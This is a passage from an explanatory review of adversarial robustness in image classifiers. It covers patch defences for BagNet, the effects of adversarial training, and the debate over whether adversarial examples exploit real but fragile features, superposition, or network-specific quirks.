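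This fits poorly with the idea that the network sums many weak features. A one-pixel shift leaves nearly every local feature inside the crop, so a sum of hundreds of small contributions should barely change. A large drop in confidence suggests that a few features have a large effect, or that each feature's score depends heavily on how the pixels line up with the network's filters. The experiment did not distinguish between these explanations, and it did not include a BagNet.

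### Why small patches limit tampering

In a BagNet, an adversarial patch such as a printed sticker can affect only the scores of the windows that overlap it. (A "window" here is one of the square patches that BagNet scores, to avoid confusion with the attacker's patch.)

Along one axis, a window $r$ pixels wide overlaps a tampered strip $p$ pixels wide from $p+r-1$ possible starting positions. If the network uses only every $s$-th position, the number of affected windows is at most

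$$\left\lceil\frac{p+r-1}{s}\right\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. For a tampered square 32 pixels wide, which covers 2% of a 224-pixel image, and windows 8 pixels apart, the formula gives:

| Network | Affected windows | All windows | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 5 × 5 | 27 × 27 | 3% |
| BagNet-17 | 6 × 6 | 26 × 26 | 5% |
| BagNet-33 | 8 × 8 | 24 × 24 | 11% |

Each unit in the last layer of ResNet-50 has a receptive field wider than the picture, so one sticker can reach essentially all of these units, though its influence is uneven. When *PatchGuard* attacked ResNet-50 with a square covering 3% of each ImageNet photograph, the share of last-layer positions that favoured a wrong class rose from 59.9% to 84.4%, and the network misclassified 99.9% of the images. The attack succeeded without changing every position because it produced extremely large scores for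 the wrong class at the positions it did change.

The same trick works on an undefended BagNet. Suppose the right class leads a wrong one by 2 points in each of BagNet-17's 676 windows. If an attacker controls 36 of them, the right class still has a total lead of 1,280 points in the other 640. The attacker can overturn that by giving the wrong class a 36-point lead in each tampered window. BagNet scores can exceed 50 even on clean images, so a lead of that size is not extreme.

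### Limiting or deleting the evidence

Clipped BagNet, a 2020 defence by Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, limits how much any window can contribute. *PatchGuard* describes the defence as replacing each score $u$ with $\tanh(0.05u-1)$, which always lies between −1 and 1. A score of 50 becomes about 0.91, and a score of 5,000 becomes about 1. An attacker who tampers with 36 windows can therefore give a wrong class a lead of at most 72 in those windows. If the right class leads by more than that in the untouched windows, no sticker of that size can change the answer.

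*PatchGuard* deletes suspicious evidence instead. For each class, it sets negative scores to zero, finds the block of windows with the highest total, and removes that block before adding up the rest. Let $t$ be a wrong class's evidence outside the tampered block, $e$ the evidence that the attacker puts inside it, and $e'$ the evidence in the block that the defence removes. The removed block has the highest total, so $e'\ge e$, and what remains is

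$$t+e-e'\;\le\;t$$

The attacker gains nothing by making the false evidence stronger. The attacker can still erase evidence for the right class, and the defence may then remove another block of it. *PatchGuard* therefore certifies an image only if the right class would still win after both losses, wherever the sticker is. Certified accuracy is the share of images that pass this test:

| Images and tampered area | Clipped BagNet: clean | Clipped BagNet: certified | *PatchGuard*: clean | *PatchGuard*: certified |
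|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1% | 49.5% | 13.4% | 55.1% | 32.3% |
| ImageNet, 3% | 49.5% | 3.1% | 54.1% | 19.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.4% | 84.2% | 44.2% | 84.5% | 63.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 2.4% | 84.2% | 9.3% | 83.9% | 47.3% |

The CIFAR-10 figures need careful interpretation because the researchers enlarged the images from 32 to 192 pixels across. A 17-pixel window is therefore less than three original pixels across, though the enlargement blends in some neighbouring pixels. Without a defence, BagNet-17 still classified 85.4% of these images correctly.

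Deleting any one 6 by 6 block of the network's 22 by 22 scores reduced average accuracy only from 85.4% to 84.7%. But while the network misclassified 14.6% of images with nothing deleted, it misclassified 27.0% for at least one position of the block. About one in seven of the images it had classified correctly thus depended on a single region, so the evidence is less evenly spread than the average suggests.

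Smaller windows helped most against larger stickers. When a square sticker covered 6.2% of a CIFAR-10 image, the defended BagNet-9 had a certified accuracy of 37.5%, compared with 20.6% for BagNet-33, but BagNet-9's clean accuracy was 13 points lower.

Training can also make the evidence less concentrated. *PatchGuard* trains its BagNet with the strongest block of evidence for the correct class hidden, so the network must rely on evidence elsewhere in the image. This raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 31.7% to 47.3% for the 2.4% square, and clean accuracy also rose slightly.

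Small features spread across the picture therefore help against a sticker, as long as no window can dominate the total. *DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) uses the same combination of small receptive fields and restricted totals to protect object detectors. None of these guarantees covers a faint perturbation of the whole image, which reaches every window.

### What adversarial training changes

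If small features make networks vulnerable to faint perturbations, adversarial training should replace them with larger ones. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. Adversarial training raised ResNet-50's accuracy under attack from 0.35% to 36.1% but lowered its accuracy on clean images from 76.1% to 57.9%.

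The clearest internal change was in the first layer, where the filters became smoother, meaning that neighbouring weights differed less. After this change, AlexNet's first-layer maps were about equally smooth with and without pixel noise in the image, while noise made the ordinary network's maps visibly rougher.

Smoother filters help because they usually produce a stronger signal. For example, one filter might have nine weights of 1/9, and another might have five weights of 1/9 and four of −1/9 in a chequered pattern. On a uniform area with brightness 90, the first outputs 90 and the second outputs 10. Random noise disturbs both outputs equally, and an attacker who can change each pixel by 1 can move either output by 1, so the smooth filter is more robust only because its signal is stronger. Smooth filters usually have this advantage on photographs, which contain much more contrast over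 broad areas than from one pixel to the next.

*Towards Building More Robust Models with Frequency Bias* (2023) supports this explanation. An ordinary network became more vulnerable to noise as the noise varied more rapidly from pixel to pixel, and adversarial training greatly reduced that vulnerability.

Smoother filters do not guarantee better accuracy in noise, however. Chen and colleagues tested each pair of networks on damaged versions of photographs that both had classified correctly:

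| Network | Gaussian noise | Pixelation | Reduced contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ordinary | 10.8% | 57.7% | 18.1% |
| AlexNet, adversarial training | 56.0% | 80.7% | 1.9% |
| GoogLeNet, ordinary | 56.4% | 82.7% | 79.0% |
| GoogLeNet, adversarial training | 26.6% | 81.0% | 22.3% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 45.7% | 71.1% | 61.5% |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 33.6% | 83.8% | 3.4% |

Accuracy under noise rose for AlexNet but fell for the other two networks. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training helped against noise on CIFAR-10, whereas Geirhos and colleagues found that stronger adversarial training made ImageNet networks more sensitive to random damage. Robustness to noise and robustness to attacks are therefore less closely linked in practice than the flat-boundary formula suggests, at least for noise much larger than the perturbations used in training. Under reduced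 contrast, accuracy collapsed in all three networks. A plausible reason is that these networks do not respond to faint patterns, and lowering the contrast makes every pattern faint.

In the cue-conflict test, the adversarially trained networks classified images by shape rather than texture 67% of the time, compared with 25% for ordinary ones. The changes in their inner units seem to contradict this. Chen and colleagues labelled each unit by comparing where it responded with regions people had marked as an object, a part, a texture, a colour and so on. Adversarial training doubled the number of colour units in GoogLeNet and increased texture units by a third, while object and part units became rarer.

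The contradiction mostly disappears when we look at how the units affect the network's answers. Chen and colleagues switched them off one at a time and counted how many shape and texture answers changed. In ordinary AlexNet, units labelled "texture" mattered about twice as much for texture answers as for shape answers. In the adversarially trained version, they mattered about equally for both. A simple local pattern can be evidence for either shape or texture. For example, one unit in the ordinary network, labelled "spiralled", also responded to wheels and clocks, and switching it off made the network miss some clocks it had recognised by shape.

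So a network can become much more robust while relying more on simple features, and probably without relying more on whole objects. This fits the earlier finding that adversarial training barely improved scores on the visual anagrams. It also suggests that a feature's fragility depends more on how faint its pattern is than on how small an area it covers. But the unit labels do not measure area, and a unit that responds to "sky" may use a large part of the picture. Adversarially training a BagNet-33 would be a cleaner test, because its features cannot cover more than 33×33 pixels. If it gained about as much robustness as ResNet-50 does, small size could not be the main cause of the fragility.

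## Whether adversarial examples work by changing real but fragile features

Adversarial training makes a network more robust partly by making it less responsive to faint patterns, but this doesn't show what those patterns are. They might be real evidence about the class, which helps a network classify ordinary photographs and which an attacker can reverse. Or they might be accidents of one network's weights, unrelated to what cats or cars look like. In the first case, fragility is a by-product of accuracy and will persist as long as training rewards accuracy alone. In the second, better training might remove it with little loss of accuracy.

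Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, make the best-known case for real evidence.

### What counts as a non-robust feature

Ilyas and colleagues start with two classes, so that the label $y$ is +1 or −1. A feature $f$ is any function that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. It is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

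$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\,f(x)\,\big]\ge\rho>0$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images. The feature is robustly useful if it still tends to agree after the worst perturbation $\delta$ from an allowed set $\Delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta\in\Delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0$$

A non-robust feature passes the first test and fails the second.

Under these formulas, a non-robust feature need not be small. The faint camera stripes in the earlier example fill the frame but are non-robust, and the logo on the van is robust even though it fits inside a patch. Whether a feature is robust also depends on $\Delta$. If $\Delta$ allows the attacker to put a sticker on the picture, the logo becomes non-robust, because the sticker can cover it.

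Under the formulas, non-robust features don't have to be weak either. In the earlier example with 10,000 features, each feature has a usefulness of 0.03, and a shift of 0.06 turns that into −0.03. But the sum of all 10,000, suitably rescaled, is also a feature, with a usefulness of about 0.95, which the same shift turns into about −0.95. One can therefore describe the same classifier as relying on 10,000 weak non-robust features or on a single strong one.

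Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, goes further and calls the definition vacuous. For any robust feature, one can construct a non-robust one that has the same value on every natural image and differs only on altered images. We therefore learn nothing about natural images from the existence of non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definition admits some artificial cases, and rely on their experiments to show that the features they have in mind are not just artificial cases.

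### Learning from labels that look wrong

The main experiment starts with an ordinary training set and a network trained on it. For each image, the researchers pick another class and compute a small perturbation that makes the network assign the image to that class. They then store the perturbed image with the new class as its label, so a picture of a dog might be labeled "cat". To a person, the new training set looks like the old one with wrong labels. The researchers train a fresh network on this set and test it on clean, correctly labeled images.

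If the perturbations were only quirks of the first network, the second would learn nothing about real cats. In fact it learned a good deal:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Nine broad ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, new label set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score about 10% on CIFAR-10 and 11% on the ImageNet classes.

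A perturbation towards "cat" might add faint visible cat features, and a network could learn from them when the labels are otherwise random. Ilyas and colleagues cite Gabriel Goh's finding that this effect accounts for a small amount of accuracy. The fixed rule counters the effect by giving every dog the same wrong label, so visible dog features predict "cat" throughout the training set. A network that learned from those features would classify clean images of dogs as cats. Reaching 43.7% accuracy despite this is strong evidence that the perturbations contain information about the real classes.

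*Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on five sets of medical images, including tissue slides, X-rays and ultrasound. The new networks did much better than chance on all five. They reached 59.2% accuracy on tissue slides, where guessing would give 11%, and 81.6% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where guessing would give 50%. Mouton and colleagues used only random labels, so some of this accuracy could come from the leak.

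They also found that avoiding non-robust features lowered accuracy on undamaged tissue slides, where an ordinary network scored 88.6% and an adversarially trained one 76.1%. When they added noise, blur and other damage to the slides, the adversarially trained network did better, scoring 45.8% against 24.9% for the ordinary one. Non-robust features on these slides therefore seem vulnerable to ordinary damage as well as to attacks, although adversarial training may change more than which features a network uses.

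In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove non-robust features from the training images. For each training image, they altered a randomly chosen second image until it produced the same response as the first in the last internal layer of an adversarially trained network. The altered image keeps the first image's label and in principle contains only the class features that that network uses. Ordinary training on these altered images produced a network with some resistance to attack, which suggests that part of the fragility comes from the data.

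The resistance is limited, though. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated this on CIFAR-10. When an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 3 levels out of 255, accuracy was 3.7% for an ordinary network, 42.2% for one trained on the filtered images and 83.2% for an adversarially trained one. At 8 levels, accuracy fell to 2.0% for the network trained on filtered images and 61.6% for the adversarially trained one. They found that the network trained on filtered images had gone back to using non-robust features. They attribute this to robust features containing useful non-robust ones, so filtering the images cannot force a network to use only the robust version.

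Real but fragile features would also explain why a perturbation computed for one network often fools another, since two networks trained on similar images should learn similar features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on images they had perturbed to fool a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's perturbations most often fooled the designs that learned most from those images.

### Perturbations that teach nothing about the classes

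Nakkiran showed that an attacker can also fool a network without using such features. He trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 as the target, $f$, and ten more from different random starting weights, $f_1,\dots,f_{10}$. For an image $x$ of class $y$ and a wrong class $t$, he looked for a small perturbation that minimises

$$L\big(f,\,x+\delta,\,t\big)+\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L\big(f_i,\,x+\delta,\,y\big)$$

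where $L$ is the training loss. The first term pushes the target network towards the wrong answer, and the second keeps the other ten on the right one. Any feature that all the networks share would move them together, so the perturbation has to exploit something peculiar to the target.

He then repeated the fixed-rule experiment with both kinds of perturbation, moving each label on by one class. The figures are for perturbations limited by the max norm:

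| | Ordinary perturbations | Nakkiran's perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| Fool the target network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Fool a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Network trained on them: true label | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Network trained on them: label moved on by one | 40.4% | 75.9% |

His perturbations almost always fool the network they target but almost never fool another network. A network trained on the perturbed images learns to give their visible content the wrong labels, and learns nothing from the perturbations. So adversarial examples need not involve any real feature of the classes.

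The first column also supports Ilyas and colleagues less than their own results do, because even with ordinary perturbations the network learned more from the visible features than from the hidden ones. The order reversed when the perturbations were limited by Euclidean length, with 33.2% for the true label and 27.3% for the other. The amount of real information in a perturbation evidently depends on how the perturbation is computed.

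Nakkiran's second example has no fragile features in the data. The images are entirely black or entirely white, with slight pixel noise, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. Overall brightness separates them so clearly that a simple classifier could withstand changes of 0.9 per pixel, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. When a ResNet-18 was trained until it fitted 99.9% of the 10,000 labels, a change of 0.01 was enough to change its prediction on almost every test image. The network was robust after one pass through the data. It became fragile while memorising the wrong labels, which required reacting sharply to tiny differences between nearly identical images.

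The task is artificial, but it clearly separates fragility from small size. The only real evidence fills the whole picture and is about as strong as evidence can be, yet ordinary training still produced a fragile network.

Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from non-robust features, and a footnote in their 2019 paper says the claim is not meant to cover all of them. They argue that as long as some do, correcting the quirks of individual networks will not eliminate adversarial examples. They also point out that Nakkiran's perturbations do not fool other networks, and that training on them does not help a network classify ordinary images. They would expect both results if shared features explain why other perturbations transfer and are useful for training. Both sides therefore accept that some adversarial examples come from non-robust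 features and some do not, but they have not settled how common each kind is.

### How often attacks use shared features

Crawford and colleagues estimate this by checking whether other networks react to a perturbation. They train four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights and average their output probabilities, written $\tilde f$. They then compare the average for the original image $x$ with the average for the perturbed image $x'$:

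$$\text{score}=\frac{\mathrm{JS}\big(\tilde f(x),\,\tilde f(x')\big)}{\text{typical JS between clean images of the two classes}}$$

The Jensen–Shannon distance (JS) is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. A score of 1 means the perturbation changed the copies' output as much as replacing a dog with a real cat would. A score near 0 means it affected only the network under attack.

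The measure depends on separately trained copies learning the same predictive features, so that a change to a real feature affects all of them. Crawford and colleagues expect this assumption to fail for some designs and datasets, especially where results vary a lot between training runs. The score could also count a weakness unrelated to the classes as a feature, because copies with the same design and training data may share that weakness.

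A separate test supports the distinction between real features and quirks. Real features should survive changes that the network has learned to ignore, whereas a quirk may depend on the exact pixels. Crawford and colleagues applied the same random flips, crops, slight rotations and colour changes to the attacked images as were used in training. Ordinary attack images kept their false label 95% of the time. Images attacked by Nakkiran's method kept it only 4% of the time, and 86% went back to the correct label.

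The next table shows how the share of successful attacks scoring below 0.1 changes with attack strength, for an ordinary attack on a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. Crawford and colleagues treat attacks with these scores as exploiting quirks. The last two columns are for a network trained by sharpness-aware minimisation, a method that favours weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much.

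| Largest change, out of 255 | Ordinary: accuracy under attack | Ordinary: quirks | Sharpness-aware: accuracy under attack | Sharpness-aware: quirks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.5% | 64.3% | 79.1% | 27.8% |
| 3 | 3.7% | 39.6% | 7.5% | 16.2% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 0.7% | 3.8% |
| 8 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.2% |

Weak attacks mostly exploit quirks, while strong ones almost always change features that the copies share. But attack strength may exaggerate this difference. A very weak attack succeeds mainly on images that the network was already close to getting wrong. It may change a real feature just enough to fool that network but not four others that were more confident. The attack would then get a low score even though it used a real feature, so the share of the weakest attacks attributed to quirks is probably too high.

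The sharpness-aware network provides better evidence that quirks and fragile features are separate weaknesses. It had far fewer quirks than the ordinary network, but the smallest change that moved the shared features was the same for both, about 0.013 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Adversarial training raised that figure to 0.051. If quirks and fragile features were the same weakness, it would be hard to explain why sharpness-aware training reduced only the quirks.

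### Fragile pieces of robust patterns

Adversarial perturbations look like noise, but Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, suggest that many of them change a network's response to small pieces of recognisable patterns, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. On this view, a network has both robust and non-robust ways of detecting the same dog.

To test this, they trained networks on relabelled images, from which the networks should learn only non-robust features, then tested them on filtered images, which should contain only robust ones. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the networks would score no better than chance. On CIFAR-10 they scored 21–23%, against 10% for guessing. The fixed-rule version scored only 11–14%, but in that version the visible features should have pulled accuracy below 10%. On nine ImageNet classes, with images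 shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, the fixed-rule network scored 22–24%, about twice the rate of guessing.

So at least some non-robust features go together with robust ones. But Springer and colleagues' test doesn't measure how much of the picture those features cover. A network that responded too sharply to a dog's whole outline could pass the test as easily as one that responded too sharply to just the nose.

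Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Compression Is the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility*, also think that non-robust features can be parts of robust ones, but they attribute adversarial fragility to the network rather than the data. Their simplest proof uses $d$ random points in a space of $d$ dimensions, each with its own label. Any two points lie at least about $\sqrt{2d}$ apart, so a classifier that picks the label of the nearest point stays correct under any perturbation up to half that length, which is about 71 when $d$ is 10,000.

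Now suppose a linear network outputs exactly 1 for the right class and 0 for all the others. Its score for a class must be 0 at the other 9,999 points, so the score can depend only on the part of that class's point that is perpendicular to all of them. With so many other points, this part typically has a length of only about 1, while the whole point has a length of about 100. An attacker needs to change only this part, so a perturbation whose length does not grow with $d$ is enough.

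This reverses the usual explanation that networks are fragile because they add up many weak features. The nearest-point classifier is robust because it uses evidence from all 10,000 dimensions, and the network is fragile because it uses almost none of that evidence. The two explanations are compatible, since the earlier example limited the change to each feature, while Gao and colleagues limit the Euclidean length of the whole change. But the proof is a reason not to infer that a network adds up many features just because it is fragile. The proof also depends on a strict condition, that the network outputs exactly 1 or 0 for as many classes as there are dimensions. ImageNet has only 1,000 classes, and each image has 150,528 numbers. Gao and colleagues extend the argument to some non-linear networks and report that experiments on trained networks, including ImageNet ones, agree with it.

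### Features that share the same dimensions

Another explanation concerns how a network stores its features. A layer with 20 units has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another. If the network represents 100 features there, their directions must overlap, which researchers call superposition. Let $a_i$ be the strength of feature $i$ and $v_i$ its direction, with length 1. Reading feature $j$ from the layer's output $h$ then gives

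$$v_j\cdot h=a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,(v_i\cdot v_j)$$

The sum is interference from the other features, which is usually small in a natural image because most features are absent. An attacker can choose many features whose interference pushes in the same direction and activate each one slightly.

For example, suppose that one feature overlaps with 100 others by 0.1 each, and that the attacker can change the strength of any feature by at most 0.05. Changing only the target feature moves its reading by 0.05. Changing the others as well adds 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5, for a total of 0.55. As before, many small changes add up to a large one, but here the changed features need not be related to the class. If the limit is instead on the Euclidean length of the whole change, the overlaps increase the attacker's effect by a factor of only about 1.4.

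Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. When each feature is absent more often, such a network packs in more features. They found that denser packing generally made the networks easier to attack, although vulnerability dipped where features shared a dimension in opposite directions. Adversarial training also reduced the packing, so in these toy networks packing and vulnerability affect each other.

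Gorton and Lewis have weaker evidence from a real network, a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. Nobody can yet set the amount of superposition in such a network or measure it directly. They used sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's output as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. The autoencoders reconstructed the layers of adversarially trained networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. They know of no other explanation, but robust networks may discard fine detail and so leave less to reconstruct, whether or not the remaining features overlap less.

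They also found that a strong attack raised the number of active dictionary entries in the last stage from about 126 to 351, while a weaker, one-step attack left it almost unchanged at 128. The increase under the strong attack is what we would expect from interference, but a strong perturbation might also activate more entries because it produces unusual images that the dictionary describes badly.

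Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used how features overlap to predict which perturbation should work best. In small linear networks, the attacks they found by trial had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the prediction, where 1 is a perfect match. As different networks' feature arrangements became more alike, the share of attacks that transferred between them rose from 5% to 98%. They also found the predicted patterns in vision transformers whose last layers they had deliberately narrowed. They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but is not the only possible cause.

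The superposition account also has to explain how networks can learn from relabelled images. Gorton and Lewis suggest that a perturbation towards "cat" contains combinations of useful features that happen to interfere with "cat". A new network could learn from these if it packed its features in a similar way. They did not test this explanation. Ilyas and colleagues attribute the learning to faint traces of cat in the perturbation, whereas under Gorton and Lewis's explanation it might come from faint traces of wheels and grass.

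*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) combines the two accounts by proposing that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, which leaves fewer to pack into the same space. Elimadi used the same kind of toy network, with 30 strong features and 70 faint ones, and treated the faint ones as non-robust. After adversarial training, the network had dropped exactly those 70 at each of the four sparsity levels tested. Ordinary training dropped none at the two levels where features were most often absent.

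The match is perfect, but the set-up made it very likely. The strong features are 30 times as large as the faint ones, so with a squared-error loss a faint feature matters about 900 times less. Elimadi also set the size of the attack to a tenth of the average length of the input, which comes mostly from the strong features. By a rough calculation, the attack is five to seven times as large as the highest value a faint feature can take. Reconstructing such a feature under attack is nearly hopeless, and ignoring it barely increases the loss. But the relabelling experiment shows that faint features can be valuable in an image classifier. Elimadi names work on real networks as the next step.

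### Fine detail in unaltered photographs

All of these studies infer what a network uses from images that someone has attacked. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, instead compared an ordinary and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on the 50,000 clean validation images of ImageNet:

| | Robust network right | Robust network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network right | 33,071 (66%) | 5,002 (10%) |
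| Ordinary network wrong | 2,140 (4%) | 9,787 (20%) |

They then removed fine detail with a filter that deletes every wave pattern above a chosen frequency. Removing patterns that repeat more often than about every 7.5 pixels cut the ordinary network's accuracy from 100% to 23.7% on the 5,002 images that only it got right. A milder filter, with a limit of about 4.5 pixels, raised the ordinary network's accuracy from 0% to 31.8% on the 2,140 images that only the robust network got right. Zhang and colleagues conclude that fine detail sometimes misleads a network on ordinary photographs, and call such detail a "natural jammer".

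The way Zhang and colleagues selected the images could explain part of both results. They chose one set that the network classified correctly and one that it misclassified, so its accuracy starts at 100% on the first and 0% on the second. Any change to the images can only lower the first figure and raise the second. Some of the 2,140 errors were presumably near misses, which almost any small disturbance might correct.

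Zhang and colleagues' own cropping test suggests that this matters. They trimmed 2% off each picture and enlarged the rest to the original size, which leaves most fine detail in place. This removed 738 of the 2,140 images (about 34%) from the set and added 873 new ones. Some of the 738 left because the robust network began to make a mistake, so the 34% is not directly comparable with the 31.8% recovery. Still, we would expect these numbers if many of the images lie near the boundary between a right and a wrong answer. If neither network's overall accuracy changes much, new errors must roughly replace the old ones, so the set can stay about the same size while its members change, though Zhang and colleagues see this as a paradox.

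They report no results for filtering the images that both networks got wrong, which would roughly show how many errors the filter corrects by luck. A better control would replace the robust network with a second ordinary one. If the filter then corrected about as many of the images that only the second network got right, the corrections would have little to do with non-robust features.

Selection is a less convincing explanation for the fall to 23.7%. The overlap that Zhang and colleagues report suggests that about three-quarters of the 5,002 images stayed in their set after the 2% crop, so a mild disturbance changes a minority of these answers, while removing fine detail changes most of them. However, the filter is a much harsher change than the crop, and Zhang and colleagues report accuracy on the images that both networks got right only for the filter's milder setting, where it stayed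 at 85.1%. Even so, the ordinary network probably relied heavily on fine detail in the 10% of photographs that it got right and the robust network got wrong.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether misleading fine detail still misleads when moved to another image. They took the fine detail from donor images in the set of 2,140 and combined it with the coarse structure of images that both networks classified correctly. The combined images received the donor's wrong label only 0.17% of the time. Donor images reassembled from their own fine detail and coarse structure kept their wrong label 99.9% of the time.

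This counts against the idea that the fine detail consists of local features that are each enough to produce their class wherever they appear. If a beak-like texture were enough to produce "flamingo" by itself, it should do so more often than once in 600 attempts. The result counts less against weak features that add up. Suppose the donor's coarse structure favours the right breed of dog over a similar one by 1 point, and its fine detail favours the wrong breed by 2, so the classifier picks the wrong breed. In a photograph of a lorry, the coarse structure may favour "lorry" over that breed by 10 points, so the same 2 points would not change the label. Few labels would therefore transfer even if the classifier simply added up independent pieces of evidence. Measuring how much the transplanted detail raises the score of the donor's wrong class would separate the two possibilities.

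### Which results concern small patches

The relabelling experiments, Nakkiran's perturbations and the measure of Crawford and colleagues concern only the fragility of features, not their size. Most use images 32 pixels wide, which would fit inside a single BagNet-33 patch. Ilyas and colleagues also used larger ImageNet pictures, but their perturbations could cover the whole picture, and the new network could combine evidence from anywhere in it. The superposition studies concern how a network stores features, which can be of any size.

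Three results bear on the size of fragile features. The black and white images show that a network can be fragile when the only real evidence fills the picture. Springer and colleagues make it plausible that some fragile features are pieces of larger patterns, without measuring the pieces. The filtering experiment of Zhang and colleagues comes closest to measuring size in real photographs, but it measures how fine a pattern is, not how much of the picture it covers. Stripes that repeat every five pixels can fit inside a 9-pixel patch or extend across the whole photograph.

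Training BagNet-17 on perturbed, relabelled images of full ImageNet size would be a more direct test. The perturbations would have to come from an ordinary ResNet-50, so that they aren't forced to suit small patches. If BagNet-17 then did well on clean photographs, relative to its accuracy after normal training, much of what attacks on the ResNet-50 exploit would have to fit within patches of 17 × 17 pixels. A poor score would be harder to interpret, because BagNet-17 might learn different features from the same patches. Repeating the test with perturbations computed for another BagNet would show whether BagNet-17 can learn from relabelled images at all.
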